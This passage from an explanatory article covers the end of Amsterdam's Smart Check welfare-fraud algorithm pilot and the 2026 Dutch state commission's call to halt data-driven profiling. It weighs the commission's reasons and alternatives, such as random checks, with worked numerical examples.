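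Berkers and Chen are right that a model's bias should be compared with that of the process it replaces. Smart Check did not clearly pass that test, since in the pilot it seemed to disadvantage the same groups as caseworkers did and, by Lighthouse's account, found errors no more reliably. The comparison does give the city a duty to correct its caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In a document on a council motion, the municipality (Gemeente Amsterdam) describes a letter on what the department does to limit bias, and says it wants to treat applications more as requests for help and less as something to check.

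The Participation Council no longer exists in its old form. The city council withdrew the ordinance that had established it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city's executive had proposed the withdrawal on December 12, 2023, about two weeks after Groot Wassink announced the end of the pilot, though the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

People involved in the project draw different lessons from it. Bodaar thinks the city may have started with too complicated a system or tried it too early, and says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. IJmker was glad that staff had been careful, but worried that their many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. De Zwart thinks the city was solving the wrong problem and asks why it doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

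### The 2026 call to stop profiling

In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch state advisory body on discrimination and racism, went further than Amsterdam had. In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), it called on the government to end current and planned uses of data-driven profiling, the practice of selecting people by characteristics they share with others. It offered safeguards as a fallback in case the government continues anyway. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the recommendation in weaker terms, as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place.

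The commission gives three main reasons:

- Profiling often leads to discrimination, and people can hardly defend themselves because they don't know that an agency has profiled them or how.
- Agencies present profiling as a technical choice, although it is a political decision to single out citizens without any concrete suspicion.
- Agencies often have no good evidence that profiling works better than random checks.

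It adds that focusing narrowly on catching more violations can backfire, because people outside the profile may expect fewer checks and take more risks.

The commission believes that debiasing a model cannot meet these objections because discrimination is more than a technical problem. It is also concerned about people who are selected repeatedly by different agencies. Suppose five agencies each run a model that wrongly selects 10% of one group and 8% of another, and the selections are independent. Each agency might accept a gap of 2 percentage points, but 41% of the first group and 34% of the second would face at least one needless check. If the models use similar data, they will tend to select the same people, some of whom will be checked many times. The commission therefore wants a central supervisor to look at the combined effect, which no single agency can see.

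The commission recommends checking people at random or checking everyone instead of profiling them. Both methods are easy to explain and leave less room for discrimination, but both have drawbacks. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applications contain a serious error and staff can check 70. A random check would find three or four of the errors, while caseworkers who chose which applications to check and were right a little under half the time would find about 30. Checking everyone would find more, but Amsterdam used to do this by visiting every applicant at home, a policy Bodaar wanted to improve on. Checking everyone is much easier to defend if the check is a second look at the paperwork.

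If the government keeps profiling, the commission wants it to show in advance that each use is necessary, proportionate and free of discriminatory effects, and to involve the people affected. Amsterdam's pilot supports the demand for evidence, because the model had passed its tests but did not prove fair in use. The pilot supports a complete ban less clearly, because the city found the problem through its own testing and stopped. The commission has grounds to doubt that other agencies would do the same. The Dutch probation service was warned in 2020 that OxRec, its tool for predicting reoffending, might discriminate, but kept using it about 44,000 times a year until an inspectorate reported on it in February 2026.

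The commission is also wary of the kind of algorithm that de Zwart suggested. It accepts that profiling could in theory help people, for example by finding those who miss out on support, but does not recommend this for now. It says agencies still have too little control over the effects of their profiles, and one office may later investigate people because of data that another collected to help them.
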